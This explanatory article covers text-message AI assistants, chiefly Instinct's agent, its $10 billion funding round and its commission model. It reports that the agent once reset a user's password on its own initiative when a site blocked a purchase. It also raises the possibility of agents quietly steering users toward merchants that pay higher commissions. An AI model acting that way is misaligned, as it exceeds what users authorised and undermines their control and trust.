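# Text-message AI assistants and the investment around Instinct's $1 billion round

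## What is a text-message AI assistant and how does it work?

A text-message AI assistant is a program that people text at a phone number to have it do tasks for them, such as booking a table, answering an email or cancelling a subscription. By 2026 several startups offered one, including Poke, Folk and Caddy. Instinct, a San Francisco company about a year old, is the best funded. It raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation on 28 September 2026.

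These assistants are AI agents, software that uses a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text) to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, gave the example of an email, which a chatbot only drafts, while an agent also finds the information needed and sends it. The companies behind the big chatbots are adding the same abilities, which makes the two harder to distinguish, as Caplan (2026) noted in *How I’m Using AI Agents* while testing twelve agents side by side.

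Text-message assistants differ from other agents in their messaging channel, the service that carries the conversation. SMS is the oldest channel and works on almost any mobile phone, but it carries little beyond plain text. Its successor, RCS, allows richer messages and works on Android phones and iPhones. iMessage is Apple's service for its own devices, while WhatsApp and Telegram are separate apps that many people already have. Products often combine channels. Caddy uses iMessage for iPhone owners and RCS for Android owners, according to a Ukrainian guide to the field, *Вже значна кількість ШІ агентів може отримувати текстові повідомлення як звичайна людина* (Сизов, 2026). If a phone can't receive RCS, the message can be sent by SMS instead, as Aloware, a supplier of business texting software, does. The owner of each channel sets the terms on which assistants may use it.

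### One request, step by step

Noah Shinn, Instinct's founder, gave an example in a podcast interview in September 2026. A user records a voice message saying, "I need to be in New York tonight." According to 龙's account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*, Instinct works out where the user is and books a flight based on their usual airline, seat and credit card. It then books a hotel and an Uber for the airport runs, and adds the trip to the calendar. Shinn was describing a case where everything works, and he did not explain how the product does this.

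Every text-message assistant needs some way to get incoming messages to a program. Companies such as Twilio rent software developers phone numbers that aren't tied to a phone. According to a Twilio tutorial, when a text arrives at the number, Twilio forwards it to a web address the developer has chosen, and the code at that address runs. For a voice message, software must also turn the speech into something the model can process.

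The eight-word message leaves out the departure city, the airline, the budget and the hour of tomorrow's first meeting. The assistant gets some of that from memory, which is typically a set of notes that the software writes about the user and the model reads later. Town, an assistant for small businesses, builds a private wiki on each customer, and Platformer found that it contained a personal profile, a description of communication style and a record of work patterns. The rest comes through connectors, which are authorised links that let the assistant read or act in other services, such as email or a calendar. The user normally creates a connector by logging in to the service and agreeing to the access. Pally, which sells its own assistant, warns in a buyer's guide that an assistant without connectors works only with what the user pastes into the chat, so it cannot watch an inbox.

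Memory and connectors to email and calendars are common in these assistants, but Instinct can also find the departure city without asking because it takes in the user's location. SC Media reported that it also has access to audio and to what is on the user's screen.

Now a language model plans the trip. The software gives the model the request, the relevant notes and a list of available tools (search the web, read the calendar, open a page, send a text). The model's output names the next action, and ordinary code performs it. This repeats until the job is done or stuck. The plan can change halfway because each result goes back to the model before it picks the next action. If the evening flights have sold out, the model can try a later departure, a different airport or the train.

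All agents run some form of this loop, but they use different models. Caplan found that most of the agents could switch among models from several AI companies, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rely mainly on their makers' own. Some products also split the work among specialised agents. alfred_'s product page, *SMS Assistant*, describes a router that passes each text to the agent best suited to it.

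The agent can add the trip to the calendar through a connector, but buying the ticket may be harder because some websites don't offer one. On those sites, the agent has to open the page, read it, click and type as a person would. To do this it needs a cloud computer, a remote machine where it can open websites, run programs and store files. Only some products provide one. Folk gives its agent a private cloud computer for jobs with many stages, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026), and Pally charges extra for one. Instinct's machine persists between messages and keeps the user's logins, Zeeb (2026) explained in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* on the blog of Vellum, a competitor. Instinct's agent can also get past some login checks. In 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the podcast interview, Shinn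 described the agent signing in to a website to cancel a subscription and fetching the two-step verification code from the user's own email.

This step is also the most likely to fail, because website operators have spent years learning to keep programs out. Zeeb collected reports from early Instinct users whose agent ran into CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to prove a visitor is human) and two-factor logins, and one attempt to buy tickets for a popular event crashed repeatedly. But Caplan had an agent called Hark plan an awkward rail itinerary and book it on Amtrak's website, which Caplan considers clunky.

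The products differ considerably in whether they check with the user before spending money. In Shinn's example of the New York trip, the user makes one request and the assistant does the rest without asking for approval. Elsewhere in the same interview, though, Shinn described a gatekeeper, separate from the main model, that inspects what the agent is about to do and can block it or require a second confirmation. So Instinct does ask sometimes, and the company decides when. Lindy, an assistant that began with scheduling and inbox work, holds many of its actions until the user approves them, according to Sacra's *Instinct versus Lindy security models*. Pally advises buyers to set a spending limit or ask to see the final screen. An extra text seems worthwhile for a same-day flight, which is expensive and often hard to refund, but an assistant that asks about everything saves its user very little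 work.

To pay, the agent enters a card that the user gave it earlier. Many assistants stop before this step, and according to Pally's guide only "some" complete a checkout. Those that do can be very persistent. The investor Anish Acharya, whom Zeeb cites, reported that Instinct once reset a password on its own initiative when a site blocked a purchase. In early September, Skift (2026) presented Instinct to the travel industry as a bot that could book and rebook a trip from a text thread.

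Last, the assistant texts back the result, which has to be short. The traveller gets a flight number, a hotel address and a pick-up time. alfred_ keeps its SMS replies to two or three sentences of plain text and sends links as separate messages so they are easy to tap. Unify's similar assistant breaks a long answer into several quick texts.

### Messages nobody asked for

If the flight is then delayed, a chatbot would not help until the traveller asked. Most text-message assistants can send proactive messages, meaning ones the user did not request, such as a warning about a deadline. OpenAI's agent, Dot, found an appointment in one of Caplan's emails and pointed out that it was not on the calendar. In *Instinct invite*, Neely (2026) described getting a global news brief from Instinct each morning and an alert when something disrupted the commute. Neely disclaims any link to the company, but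 the post includes an invitation to join. Shinn's example is a phone call at 2:55 p.m. about a document that needs a signature by 3:00.

A language model runs only when it receives input, which in a chatbot is the user's message. A proactive assistant therefore needs another process, running on the company's servers, to start the model while the user is silent. This process can start the model at set times, as with Poke's scheduled "Recipes" and the summary of the next day that Fambot, an assistant for families, sends parents every evening. It can also respond to an event, such as the arrival of an email. Each time, the model reviews whatever is new, compares it with the notes on the user and determines whether the matter is worth a text. Usually it isn't, and a check that produces no message may use as much computing as one that does.

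That makes proactive assistants expensive to run. Shinn gives the example of Instinct starting work at six in the morning for someone who gets up at seven. Shinn expects more than 90 percent of the model's work to happen out of the user's sight, and total computing demand to reach a hundred to a thousand times that of an AI that only answers. These are a founder's forecasts, and nobody has published measurements to compare them with. Some of the cost is avoidable because a check at six doesn't have to finish within seconds. Shinn says that handling background jobs separately from live conversation lets the same machines do three to eight times as much work.

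### Why texting, and why not

The same agent could work through an app instead of a text thread, and some do. One argument for texting is that users don't have to install or learn anything. Caplan compares it to messaging a colleague instead of walking over to the help desk. Texting also suits assistants that send the first message. A proactive message is useful only if the user reads it, and a text arrives among messages from friends and family, where people tend to look.

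Most of the numbers supporting this come from Linq, which has an interest in the result because it sells software companies access to iMessage, RCS and SMS. Linq's *What happened when Caddy moved its assistant to texting* (2026) describes a customer that began as a voice-controlled Mac app, which its founders noticed they were hardly using themselves. They connected the same underlying system to email, the workplace chat service Slack and iMessage, and iMessage "immediately took off". The comparison is sensible because only the channel changed. However, the evidence for the result is the founders' impression of their own and their friends' use, followed by a spike in usage once they had turned it into a product. Linq gives no figures for the spike.

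Linq adds two more cases. Flo Crivello, the founder of Lindy, reported that "the overwhelming majority of all traffic happens over iMessage", although Lindy offers several channels. VentNow, another customer, compared its app with native texting and found that people who texted sent about 20 percent more messages per session and were about 40 percent more active from day to day. Linq gives no sample sizes and does not explain how VentNow divided its users. Both VentNow's message count and Lindy's traffic also favor texting, because people write texts in short bursts, so more messages need not mean more tasks done. "Per session" is an odd unit as well, since Linq argues in the same article that a text thread has no sessions. The 40 percent figure is harder to explain away, but it would be more useful from a source that doesn't sell the channel. The evidence makes it plausible that people use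 an assistant more when they can text it, but gives little idea of how much more.

Linq also exaggerates when it claims that an app can't reach people until they open it, because apps send notifications all day. Texting's advantage over apps is that fewer people mute it.

The most obvious objection to texting is that a thread is a bad place to compare things. Twelve flights with different prices, stops and arrival times are easy to compare in a table with filters, but hard to compare in three sentences of plain text. Shinn wants as little interface as possible, but Instinct's agent still generates a temporary web page when a choice gets complicated. Keeping everything in one conversation also becomes a problem with long use, and several of the early Instinct users in Zeeb's survey wanted separate threads for separate jobs. Caplan, however, prefers the single thread, having lost too many old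 exchanges among hundreds of chatbot conversations.

The company that makes the assistant also gives up control over the interface. It can't add a log of what the agent did overnight to the Messages app, or a switch that turns off access to the inbox. Instinct keeps such settings on a website. Text.ai started with a chatbot in people's group chats and, after more than ten million messages, launched its own chat app, Alfi, for iOS and Android, according to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator. Alfi is only loosely comparable, because it is for groups of friends and doesn't run errands. Martin works over SMS, WhatsApp, email and the phone, and also has an iPhone app. Texting suits the New York request well because the traveller wants the trip settled and doesn't care to browse. Someone choosing a fortnight's holiday would probably want a bigger screen.

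### From chat bots to OpenClaw

Texting a computer program is not new. A Twilio tutorial from the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, teaches readers to build a bot that answers texts. Text.ai turned the idea into a product for SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram. In *Text.ai*, co-founder Shah pitched it to anyone who had tried to explain to their mother how to download an AI app. The assistant could suggest a restaurant for eight friends with different diets, but it couldn't book the table. Shah said the plan was to go "from just answers to action".

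OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, popularised the second half of that plan. In the introduction to the code they published as Moltbot, its developers described a personal assistant "you run on your own devices" that answers on the channels its owner already uses, including WhatsApp and Telegram. It works around the clock, and the owner keeps control of the machine and the data. The owner also has to install, secure and update the software, and pay an AI company to use a model. Caplan likens agents for technical users to manual cameras, which are powerful but full of settings, and the newer consumer agents to point-and-shoots.

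Instinct's early users saw it similarly. One of them, Sheel Mohnot, called it "OpenClaw for normal people", and the phrase stuck. The company runs the computer, chooses the model and holds the logins, and the user sends a text. This removes nearly all the technical work, although Neely's commute alerts still needed a data feed from the local transport agency. It also means that a startup, rather than the user, controls the machine and everything stored on it. The format soon spread beyond startups. In October 2026 OpenAI made Dot available over iMessage and RCS, letting subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan text it tasks, photos and voice messages and get updates back unprompted (Priyadarshini, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*).

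## What is Instinct and how did it reach a $10 billion valuation?

Instinct is the trading name of Spear Street Technology, Inc., a San Francisco company that Noah Shinn founded and runs. Shinn is 23 and dropped out of university, according to *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* (Weisberg, 2026), a profile in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. He was previously a researcher at Sierra, a startup headed by Bret Taylor, a former chair of OpenAI's board. He joined Sierra early on, according to *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (Heath, 2026). Unlike Sierra's AI agents, which handle customer service on behalf of businesses, Instinct's agent acts for the customer.

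Sources differ slightly on the company's age. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, gives 2026 as the founding year. According to Vellum, Forbes found California filings showing that Shinn registered the company in April 2026. But people were already using the product in February, when its private test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026). News reports from September describe the company as about a year old. Shinn most likely started building in 2025 and registered the company in California later.

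Instinct also has a team of just 14, according to DoNews' *个人AI助手Instinct宣布完成10亿美元C轮融资* (2026), a short Chinese news item from 9 October. If that's right, the company had raised close to $100 million per employee.

### A phone number, an email address and a computer

Shinn's company has given its agent its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, as an employer would for a new human assistant. Users can text it, call it or forward it emails. Neely, who uses it from Sydney through iMessage, WhatsApp and email, was pleased not to have to set up email and SMS access through outside services, as other agents had required. During sign-up, the agent looks up the new user's background on the web, which Heath counts among several features that help people get started quickly.

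Instinct uses official connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks, according to Sacra. For everything else, the agent uses its cloud computer. The company says that Instinct can "use devices the same way humans do", and Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, took this to mean that the underlying model mainly operates a computer. That is only partly true of the product Sacra describes, because email and calendar requests, which probably make up a large share of everyday use, go through connectors. Sacra calls screen-based computer use brittle and expects Instinct's costs to fall as connectors replace it.

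With the user's permission, Instinct can monitor their screen, keyboard and cursor activity. This is much broader access than most assistants ask for, and it helps explain why early users find Instinct so well informed and why some of them worry about it.

In the months before the September round, the company added several features that let the agent work outside websites and inboxes. One is a "phone concierge", which calls businesses for the user. Dotson lists restaurant reservations, doctor's appointments, cancellations and disputed bills as typical jobs. Many small restaurants and medical practices still take bookings only by phone, and a call also avoids the CAPTCHAs and login checks that stop the agent on the web. It isn't entirely clear whether the agent or a person speaks on these calls. Dotson says the agent completes them, but also likens the feature to a "human-concierge" service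 that Meta is testing for its rival agent, Muse. The company's own team of 14 is too small to make many calls.

Instinct can also follow a user's location through iMessage and, when the user arrives somewhere, send a suggestion suited to the place. Apple's Messages app lets people share their location with a friend, and an assistant with its own phone number can presumably receive it the same way, although the company behind Instinct hasn't explained how it works.

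The most unusual addition is the "trust network", which lets a user's agent deal directly with the agents of friends and colleagues the user trusts. Suppose four people want to have dinner. An ordinary assistant can check one person's calendar, but then it has to message the other three and wait for replies. If all four use Instinct and have linked their accounts, their agents can compare free evenings and food preferences and propose a plan. The agents can also send each other files, including PDFs, images and spreadsheets, so a colleague's agent could supply the budget needed for a meeting.

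This could save a lot of time, because arranging things with other people often mostly involves waiting. It also gives users a reason to bring in their friends, since an agent gains nothing from the network unless it can reach other people's agents. For now, this limits the feature considerably, because few people outside Silicon Valley have access and a typical group of four will include someone without Instinct. Instinct's terms also restrict each account to one individual, so a couple would need two linked accounts. Sacra lists shared household accounts as something the company might add later. Dotson does not explain how the agents decide what to reveal to one another, which matters a great deal because each can read its owner's email.

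Early customers have used Instinct for tasks such as rebooking disrupted trips, planning weddings and organising the document collections that startups show to investors, according to Sacra. SiliconANGLE reported that Shinn had told the *Wall Street Journal* that one person used Instinct to buy a house, but it did not say how much of the purchase the agent handled. The typical user so far is a founder, investor or executive who might otherwise employ a human assistant.

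### Which models does it use?

Instinct has not said which language model powers its assistant. Heath's impression in August was that it "seems to be orchestrating off-the-shelf models", meaning models that other companies have built and trained, with some fine-tuning of its own. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular job, here probably records of an agent completing errands, so that the model does that job better. It costs far less than training a model from scratch.

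SiliconANGLE also considered the possibility that Instinct had spent its early funding on a custom model. It noted that the cheapest way to do this would be to fine-tune an open model, which anyone can download and modify. It added that many AI services use several models, sending difficult requests to an expensive one and simple requests to a cheap one. The two accounts are therefore more similar than they seem, and both are informed guesses by outsiders.

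Shinn gave some indirect evidence in a late September interview, saying that a company making personal agents has to build its own inference pipeline (the system that runs a trained model to produce output) to keep costs down. 虎嗅网 reports that Instinct has built one and cut the cost per user enough to offer the service free. A company can only run a model in its own pipeline if it has a copy of that model. The best-known models from OpenAI and Anthropic run on computers that those companies control or rent, and customers pay for each use. So Instinct probably runs at least some of its work on open models it has adapted, and may still buy access to stronger ones for the hard parts.

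Instinct's supply of training material grows with every errand, because each one leaves a record of the steps the agent took and whether they worked. Sacra says that Instinct uses the records of successful steps to make the agent more reliable for everyone. Instinct's terms of service allow it to train on user data, and some early users have objected to this.

### Five invitations each

To use Instinct, people must join a waitlist or get one of the five invitations each existing user can give. Shinn started with about 200 close friends and family members. 龙 quotes him as saying that about five people joined on the second day and that growth then accelerated, all without any spending on marketing. By late September, someone was selling invitations to the free product on eBay for about $300 each. The eBay account comes from Shinn, and neither he nor 龙 mentions whether anyone paid. Neely was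 giving access away at the time through a public link on LinkedIn, so $300 was not the usual price.

Limiting access in this way is a familiar marketing technique. SiliconANGLE compares it with Superhuman, an email program whose waitlist once reached 180,000 people. The limit of five invitations has probably done little to slow Instinct's growth. Shinn says that about a tenth of users give away an invitation each day. At that rate, the average user would take 50 days to use up five invitations, and in a user base growing by 10 percent a day, most people joined within the past week or so.

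Rationing also has a practical purpose, since each new user adds to the computing bill. In August Heath passed on a rumour that Instinct was raising money to buy more computing power and open its waitlist, which implies that a lack of computing power was keeping people out. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported in September that the company was looking for more capacity at a time when interest in the app was high and Meta had just entered the market.

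Shinn says he spends about 40 percent of his time on planning computing capacity. Capacity takes months to arrive after a company orders it, so Instinct has to buy for the users it expects, and small differences in the daily growth rate lead to large differences in user numbers over a few months. In the interview, he gave the example of 10 percent daily growth leading to 100 million users in three or four months. The company would have to decide now whether to order enough machines for all of them. He put the cost of guessing wrong at three to four times the spending.

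His example also allows a rough estimate of the number of users, which Instinct hasn't published. At 10 percent a day, a user base multiplies by about 5,300 in 90 days and by about 93,000 in 120 days. To reach 100 million in that time, Instinct would have started with between 1,000 and 19,000 users. The true number was probably higher, because Shinn was speaking loosely and even 19,000 users would each have to spend over $50,000 a year to account for the $1 billion in annual purchases he reported in the same interview. Still, he called the user base very small, and nothing suggests that it was in the millions when investors put in $1 billion.

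### From $100 million to $1.35 billion

Startups usually raise money in a series of rounds, labelled Series A, B, C and so on, in which investors buy newly created shares. A lead investor negotiates the price, and the others generally accept it. The valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares. Rounds are normally a year or more apart, which gives a company time to show what it did with the previous money, but Instinct's last two were about a month apart.

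Instinct had raised about $100 million before it was widely known outside Silicon Valley. SiliconANGLE names the venture firms Conviction Partners and Greenoaks among the investors.

On 21 August 2026 Heath wrote that talk of Instinct and one other new assistant was dominating his social feeds. Instinct had still not officially introduced itself. Five days later it told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was raising $250 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, led jointly by Index Ventures and Benchmark. Heath had heard rumours of a "Series A", which was probably the same round, though Sacra counts it as the Series B.

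*Amid Personal Assistant Investor Frenzy, Town Nears $1 Billion Valuation* (Renbarger and Newcomer, 2026) observed that venture capitalists seemed to be the heaviest users of these products. A product that spreads by personal invitation among founders and their friends will reach investors early, and investors have the crowded calendars and frequent flights that it handles well. The investors therefore had valuable direct experience of the product and did not need to rely on a sales pitch, but they were judging demand from a group of people much like themselves.

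By mid-September, Instinct was planning to raise $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, according to people with knowledge of the round cited in The Information's *AI Agent Startup Instinct in Talks for $10 Billion Valuation*. The article reported that Sequoia Capital and Benchmark were in talks to lead the round and that Coatue Management was also in discussions. Instinct announced the round on 28 September with the same amount, valuation and three firms. Shinn's long podcast interview, his first detailed public account of the company's operations, came out the same day.

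| Date in 2026 | Round | Amount | Valuation | Investors named | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before late August | Early funding | About $100 million | Unknown | Conviction Partners, Greenoaks and others | About $100 million |
| 26 August | Series B | $250 million | $2.5 billion | Index Ventures and Benchmark, joint leads | About $350 million |
| 28 September | Series C | $1 billion | $10 billion | Sequoia, Benchmark and Coatue | About $1.35 billion |

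The two totals in press reports are cumulative, as the last column shows. Renbarger and Newcomer wrote in August that Instinct had raised $350 million, which is the early $100 million plus the Series B. The $1.35 billion in later accounts also includes the Series C.

Who led the Series C is less clear. 龙 and DoNews say Sequoia, Benchmark and Coatue led it jointly, while Dotson and Sacra say only that the three took part. The difference matters a little because Benchmark already owned shares. An existing investor gains on paper when a new round sets a higher price, so its willingness to pay four times as much is weaker evidence of the company's value than a newcomer's. Sequoia and Coatue are not among the named investors in the earlier rounds, so their agreement to the price is stronger evidence.

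### Does the $10 billion include the new money?

Instinct's $10 billion valuation is probably post-money, meaning it includes the cash investors put in during the round. DoNews describes it that way, though it is a thin source. Dotson writes that the new funding brought the valuation "to $10 billion", which also suggests a post-money figure, and startups usually announce their rounds that way.

If the $10 billion valuation includes the $1 billion raised, investors valued the existing business at $9 billion and received a tenth of the company. If it excludes the new cash, the company was worth $11 billion after the round and the investors own about 9 percent. The distinction also affects how much the price rose. If August's $2.5 billion valuation and the new one both include the cash raised, the same shares went from $2.5 billion to $9 billion, or 3.6 times their earlier value, instead of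 the fourfold rise in the headlines.

The August investors had paid $250 million for a tenth of the company. A month later, the new shares had reduced their stake to 9 percent, but it was worth $900 million at the $10 billion valuation. They could not necessarily have sold at that price, which was based on what a few firms had agreed to pay for a tenth of the company. Instinct had no revenue to check the valuation against.

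Shinn said the money would go towards reaching more users and developing the product. Instinct was still free and in early access when it announced the round, and it seems to have had no general release or paid plan by early December. It does not appear to have raised more money since, as Weisberg still gave the total as $1.35 billion in a profile on 2 December.

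## What were Instinct's investors paying for?

Instinct had no sales to judge, so its investors had to go by how people were using the product. Most of what the public knows about that use comes from Shinn's September interview with Patrick O'Shaughnessy on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. Shinn said that the number of users was growing by 10 to 11 percent a day without any marketing, and that people were buying things through Instinct at a rate of over $1 billion a year, half of it travel. He also said that 40 percent of users had shared a credit card after three weeks, and that 80 percent of those who shared something sensitive stayed.

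Investors presumably saw more before they paid than the public has seen. Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026), a sceptical post on an investment blog, criticises Instinct for publishing no retention curve, growth chart or revenue figure.

### Four numbers from a podcast

The growth figure depends on what Shinn means by a user, which could be anyone who accepted an invitation or only people who texted Instinct that week. The figure is also recent, since according to 龙, daily growth started at 1 or 2 percent and then sped up. Instinct had to grow by an average of a little under 3 percent a day to get from 200 testers in February to 100,000 users in late September.

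The figure is also hard to reconcile with Shinn's statement that a tenth of users give away an invitation each day. Those invitations would produce 10 percent growth only if every recipient joined immediately and nobody left. Either many people are joining from the waitlist, or the growth rate includes new arrivals without subtracting departures.

The $1 billion is transaction volume, the total value of purchases made through the service, and most of it goes to airlines, hotels and shops. Shinn annualised the figure by scaling up the volume from a shorter period. A rate of $1 billion a year is about $2.7 million a day. When volume grows by 10 percent a day, scaling up the latest day gives a figure almost three times as high as scaling up the latest month. If Shinn used the latest day, and volume had always grown at that pace, all the purchases in Instinct's history would add up to about $30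 million. Slower growth in the early months would raise that total, but it would still be far below $1 billion.

Accounts differ on whether Instinct's volume had reached $1 billion. 龙 quotes Shinn as saying it was "close to and above" that level, while Sacra describes it as "approaching" it. With growth of 10 percent a day, the two are only a few days apart. What counts as a purchase matters more. According to 虎嗅网's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026), a second Chinese account of the interview, some small businesses let Instinct handle their purchasing and bookkeeping, so the total may include shops' stock orders as well as families' groceries. It is also unclear whether refunds are deducted, and travellers cancel a lot of bookings.

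The 40 percent credit card figure is better than it looks in one respect, because Shinn said it takes into account people who had already stopped using Instinct. It therefore seems to be a share of everyone who joined. But it can only describe people who joined at least three weeks earlier. A user base growing by 10 percent a day multiplies by 7.4 in three weeks, so about 14 percent of users had been there long enough. With 100,000 users, that is about 13,500 people, many of them friends of Shinn or friends of those friends, who had more reason than strangers to trust the company.

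Retention is the share of users still active after a given time, which Shinn doesn't specify. Keeping 80 percent of users would be unremarkable after a week but extraordinary after six months, and few of Instinct's users joined that long ago. The figure also excludes everyone who never shared anything sensitive. If 80 percent of the people who shared a card stay, those who stay make up 32 percent of everyone who joined. Retention across all users could therefore be as low as about a third, or much higher.

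The 80 percent figure also doesn't show whether getting a hesitant user to connect a card makes that user stay, which an investor would want to know. 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026), from a Chinese venture capital news site, describes a plausible flywheel in which people hand over more data, the assistant gets better at serving them, and they hand over more. But people also hand over a credit card because they already like the product, and those people would probably have stayed anyway.

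### How long can 10 percent a day last?

At 10 percent growth a day, a 1,000-fold increase from 100,000 users to 100 million takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 73 days. Counting from the day of the announcement, Instinct would reach 100 million users on 10 December 2026 and exceed the world's population about seven weeks later.

Shinn's own estimate of three to four months fits average growth of 6 to 8 percent a day, so he may have been allowing for some slowdown or speaking loosely.

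The user counts don't show growth near this pace. Nexithon Technologies wrote on 29 September that Instinct had passed 100,000 users, and on 12 October 投中网 put the number at just over 100,000. Even twelve days of growth at 10 percent a day would have brought it to about 314,000. 投中网 may have repeated an older number, since its article mostly summarizes the September interview. Or growth may have nearly stopped, which Instinct could cause at any time by holding back invitations.

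No later count seems to be public. If Instinct had kept growing at the 10 percent rate, it would have had about 65 million users by 5 December, and an invitation-only service is very unlikely to have reached that size unnoticed. So growth has almost certainly slowed a lot. Nobody outside the company can tell whether people lost interest or Instinct ran out of machines.

### What could $1 billion of purchases earn?

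Instinct plans to stay free for users and charge the businesses that sell to them. Shinn compares this to Apple Pay and American Express, which also collect from the merchant. 投中网 reports that he considered a $100 monthly subscription but rejected it because he wants a billion people to be able to use Instinct for free.

The share of each sale that an intermediary keeps is its take rate. Shinn gave three benchmarks, which the Chinese accounts report slightly differently. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, keeps 2 to 3 percent. Amazon keeps about 10 percent or a little more, and Apple takes up to 30 percent of purchases inside apps. Applied to $1 billion of volume, they give these results:

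| Take rate | Revenue a year | $10 billion valuation as a multiple of revenue | Revenue per user per month, 100,000 users | Revenue per user per month, 314,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3% (Shopify) | $20–30 million | 333 to 500 times | $17–25 | $5–8 |
| 10% (Amazon) | $100 million | 100 times | $83 | $27 |
| 30% (Apple) | $300 million | 33 times | $250 | $80 |

All of this revenue is hypothetical, and according to Sacra Instinct has not yet decided on a take rate.

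The accounts of the interview differ on which row Shinn has in mind. 龙 quotes him as saying that he doesn't know where Instinct will end up but is aiming for the high end. 虎嗅网 writes that Instinct is not after a cut as large as Apple's. 龙's version is probably closer to what he said, because it is a direct quotation, though translated, and 虎嗅网's is a paraphrase. The two are compatible if "the high end" means something like 15 percent.

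Travel is the best argument for a high rate, because hotels already pay other companies to send them guests. Shinn estimates that high-end hotels will pay 20 to 30 percent for a booking. Half of Instinct's volume is travel, but that includes flights and airport rides, which generally earn much smaller commissions. If hotels make up half of the travel spending and pay 25 percent, and every other merchant pays 2.5 percent, Instinct would earn about $81 million a year, or 8 percent of its volume. That rate is near the middle row of the table, and the calculation assumes that every merchant agrees to pay.

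The subscription that Shinn turned down would have brought in a similar amount. At $100 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $120 million a year. Most current users would probably refuse to pay that much, but if 40 percent agreed, the company would collect $48 million a year without negotiating with hotels. Giving this up makes sense only if Instinct expects to become far larger than a subscription would allow.

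How far Instinct can grow depends partly on what each user spends. With 100,000 users, $1 billion of volume comes to $10,000 per user per year. 投中网 puts this at one sixth of average spending per person in the United States, which is about $60,000, but warns that the comparison is rough. The user count may be too low, because nobody has said when Instinct passed 100,000. If it had grown 10 percent a day for twelve days since then, it had 314,000 users, and each spent about $3,200 on average, or one twentieth of the US average.

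Even the lower average is high for a new service. Most users had joined within the previous three weeks, and many had not shared a card yet. If only 40,000 people were buying things, they were spending at an average rate of $25,000 a year each, half of it on travel. That is believable for a founder or investor who flies most weeks, especially if the employer pays for the flights, but not for most households. As Instinct reaches more ordinary customers, its volume will probably grow more slowly than its user numbers.

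### Do commissions keep the agent on the user's side?

Shinn objects to advertising because he expects future agents to be smarter than the people they work for, and he thinks it would be very dangerous for them to use that intelligence to talk people into buying things they don't want. Companies like Google and TikTok earn more when people spend longer on their services and click on more ads. Shinn's model has the advantage that a company earning a commission on completed purchases has no reason to waste anyone's time.

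But commissions create their own conflict of interest when merchants pay different rates. Suppose two equally good hotels near the user's meeting both charge $300 a night, but one pays Instinct 30 percent and the other 10 percent. Instinct earns $90 a night from the first and $30 from the second, and the user, who only sees a text confirming the booking, would not notice if Instinct favored the first. Instinct also earns more when its agent picks a more expensive room, and nothing when the agent advises the user to hold the meeting by video.

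The comparison with Apple Pay leaves out this problem. Someone who pays with Apple Pay has already picked the hotel, so Apple's fee doesn't affect the choice. Instinct's agent often picks the hotel itself, which puts the company in the position of a travel agent paid by hotels.

A single rate for all merchants would remove the reason to favour one hotel over another at the same price. Sacra describes the plan as a "blanket transaction fee", but it's hard to see one rate working across everything people buy. A grocer with thin margins can't pay what a luxury hotel pays, so a rate low enough for the grocer would give up most of the hotel revenue, which is what makes the estimates look good.

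It is also unclear why a merchant would pay at all. Today Instinct's agent can book a room on a hotel's website like any other customer, and the hotel owes Instinct no commission. Shinn says merchants will pay for distribution, meaning access to Instinct's users. But access is worth paying for only if the merchant might otherwise lose the sale, and the simplest way to make a merchant fear that is to send users to competitors who do pay. So Instinct's power to charge high commissions comes largely from its power to steer users, which is what Shinn objects to in advertising.

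Instinct could earn the money in gentler ways. Sacra suggests that merchants could build direct links for the agent to change reservations or request refunds, so that it needn't click through web pages, which often fails. A hotel might be willing to pay for bookings that go through more reliably. According to 龙, Shinn's approach is to show businesses how Instinct's users already deal with them and ask what would improve those dealings for both sides. 虎嗅网 attributes to him the advice that businesses start with a few kinds of transaction and check whether the agent increases sales.

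虎嗅网 also reports that Shinn rejects letting merchants bid for recommendations. This promise protects users more than the commission model does. Instinct could make it easier to believe by keeping commission rates away from the part of the system that chooses what to recommend, or by telling users what it would earn on each option. Sacra thinks neutrality between merchants could set Instinct apart from assistants whose owners have their own services to promote. It would be a good selling point, but Instinct would give up commission if the hotels that pay it the most are rarely the best choice.

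### The cost of an assistant that never stops working

The best-known story about Instinct involves a task that would have earned nothing under a commission model. A couple appeared on the stadium's big screen at the US Open tennis tournament, wanted the video, and gave Instinct their seat numbers. Over about 18 hours, according to 投中网, the agent contacted the organisers, looked for recordings of the match and asked customer service, until it found the staff who edited the footage and got the clip.

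Much of what users like about Instinct earns it no money. In Shinn's example, the assistant cancels unused subscriptions, then texts the user that they have saved $2,000 this month. That brings in no purchases and takes revenue away from merchants. Watching an inbox all night doesn't earn anything either. Commissions on flights and hotels have to pay for all of it, and Sacra lists this dependence among the main risks to the business.

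Computing is probably the largest cost. Whether commissions can cover it depends heavily on where an agent's computing needs fall in Shinn's range of 100 to 1,000 times a chatbot's. Instinct hasn't published its cost per user, but as an illustration, if a chatbot cost ten cents per user per month to run, an agent that needed 100 times as much computing would cost $10. Instinct could afford that on Shopify's take rate with 100,000 users spending $10,000 a year each. At 1,000 times, the agent would cost $100, and even Amazon's rate would not cover that.

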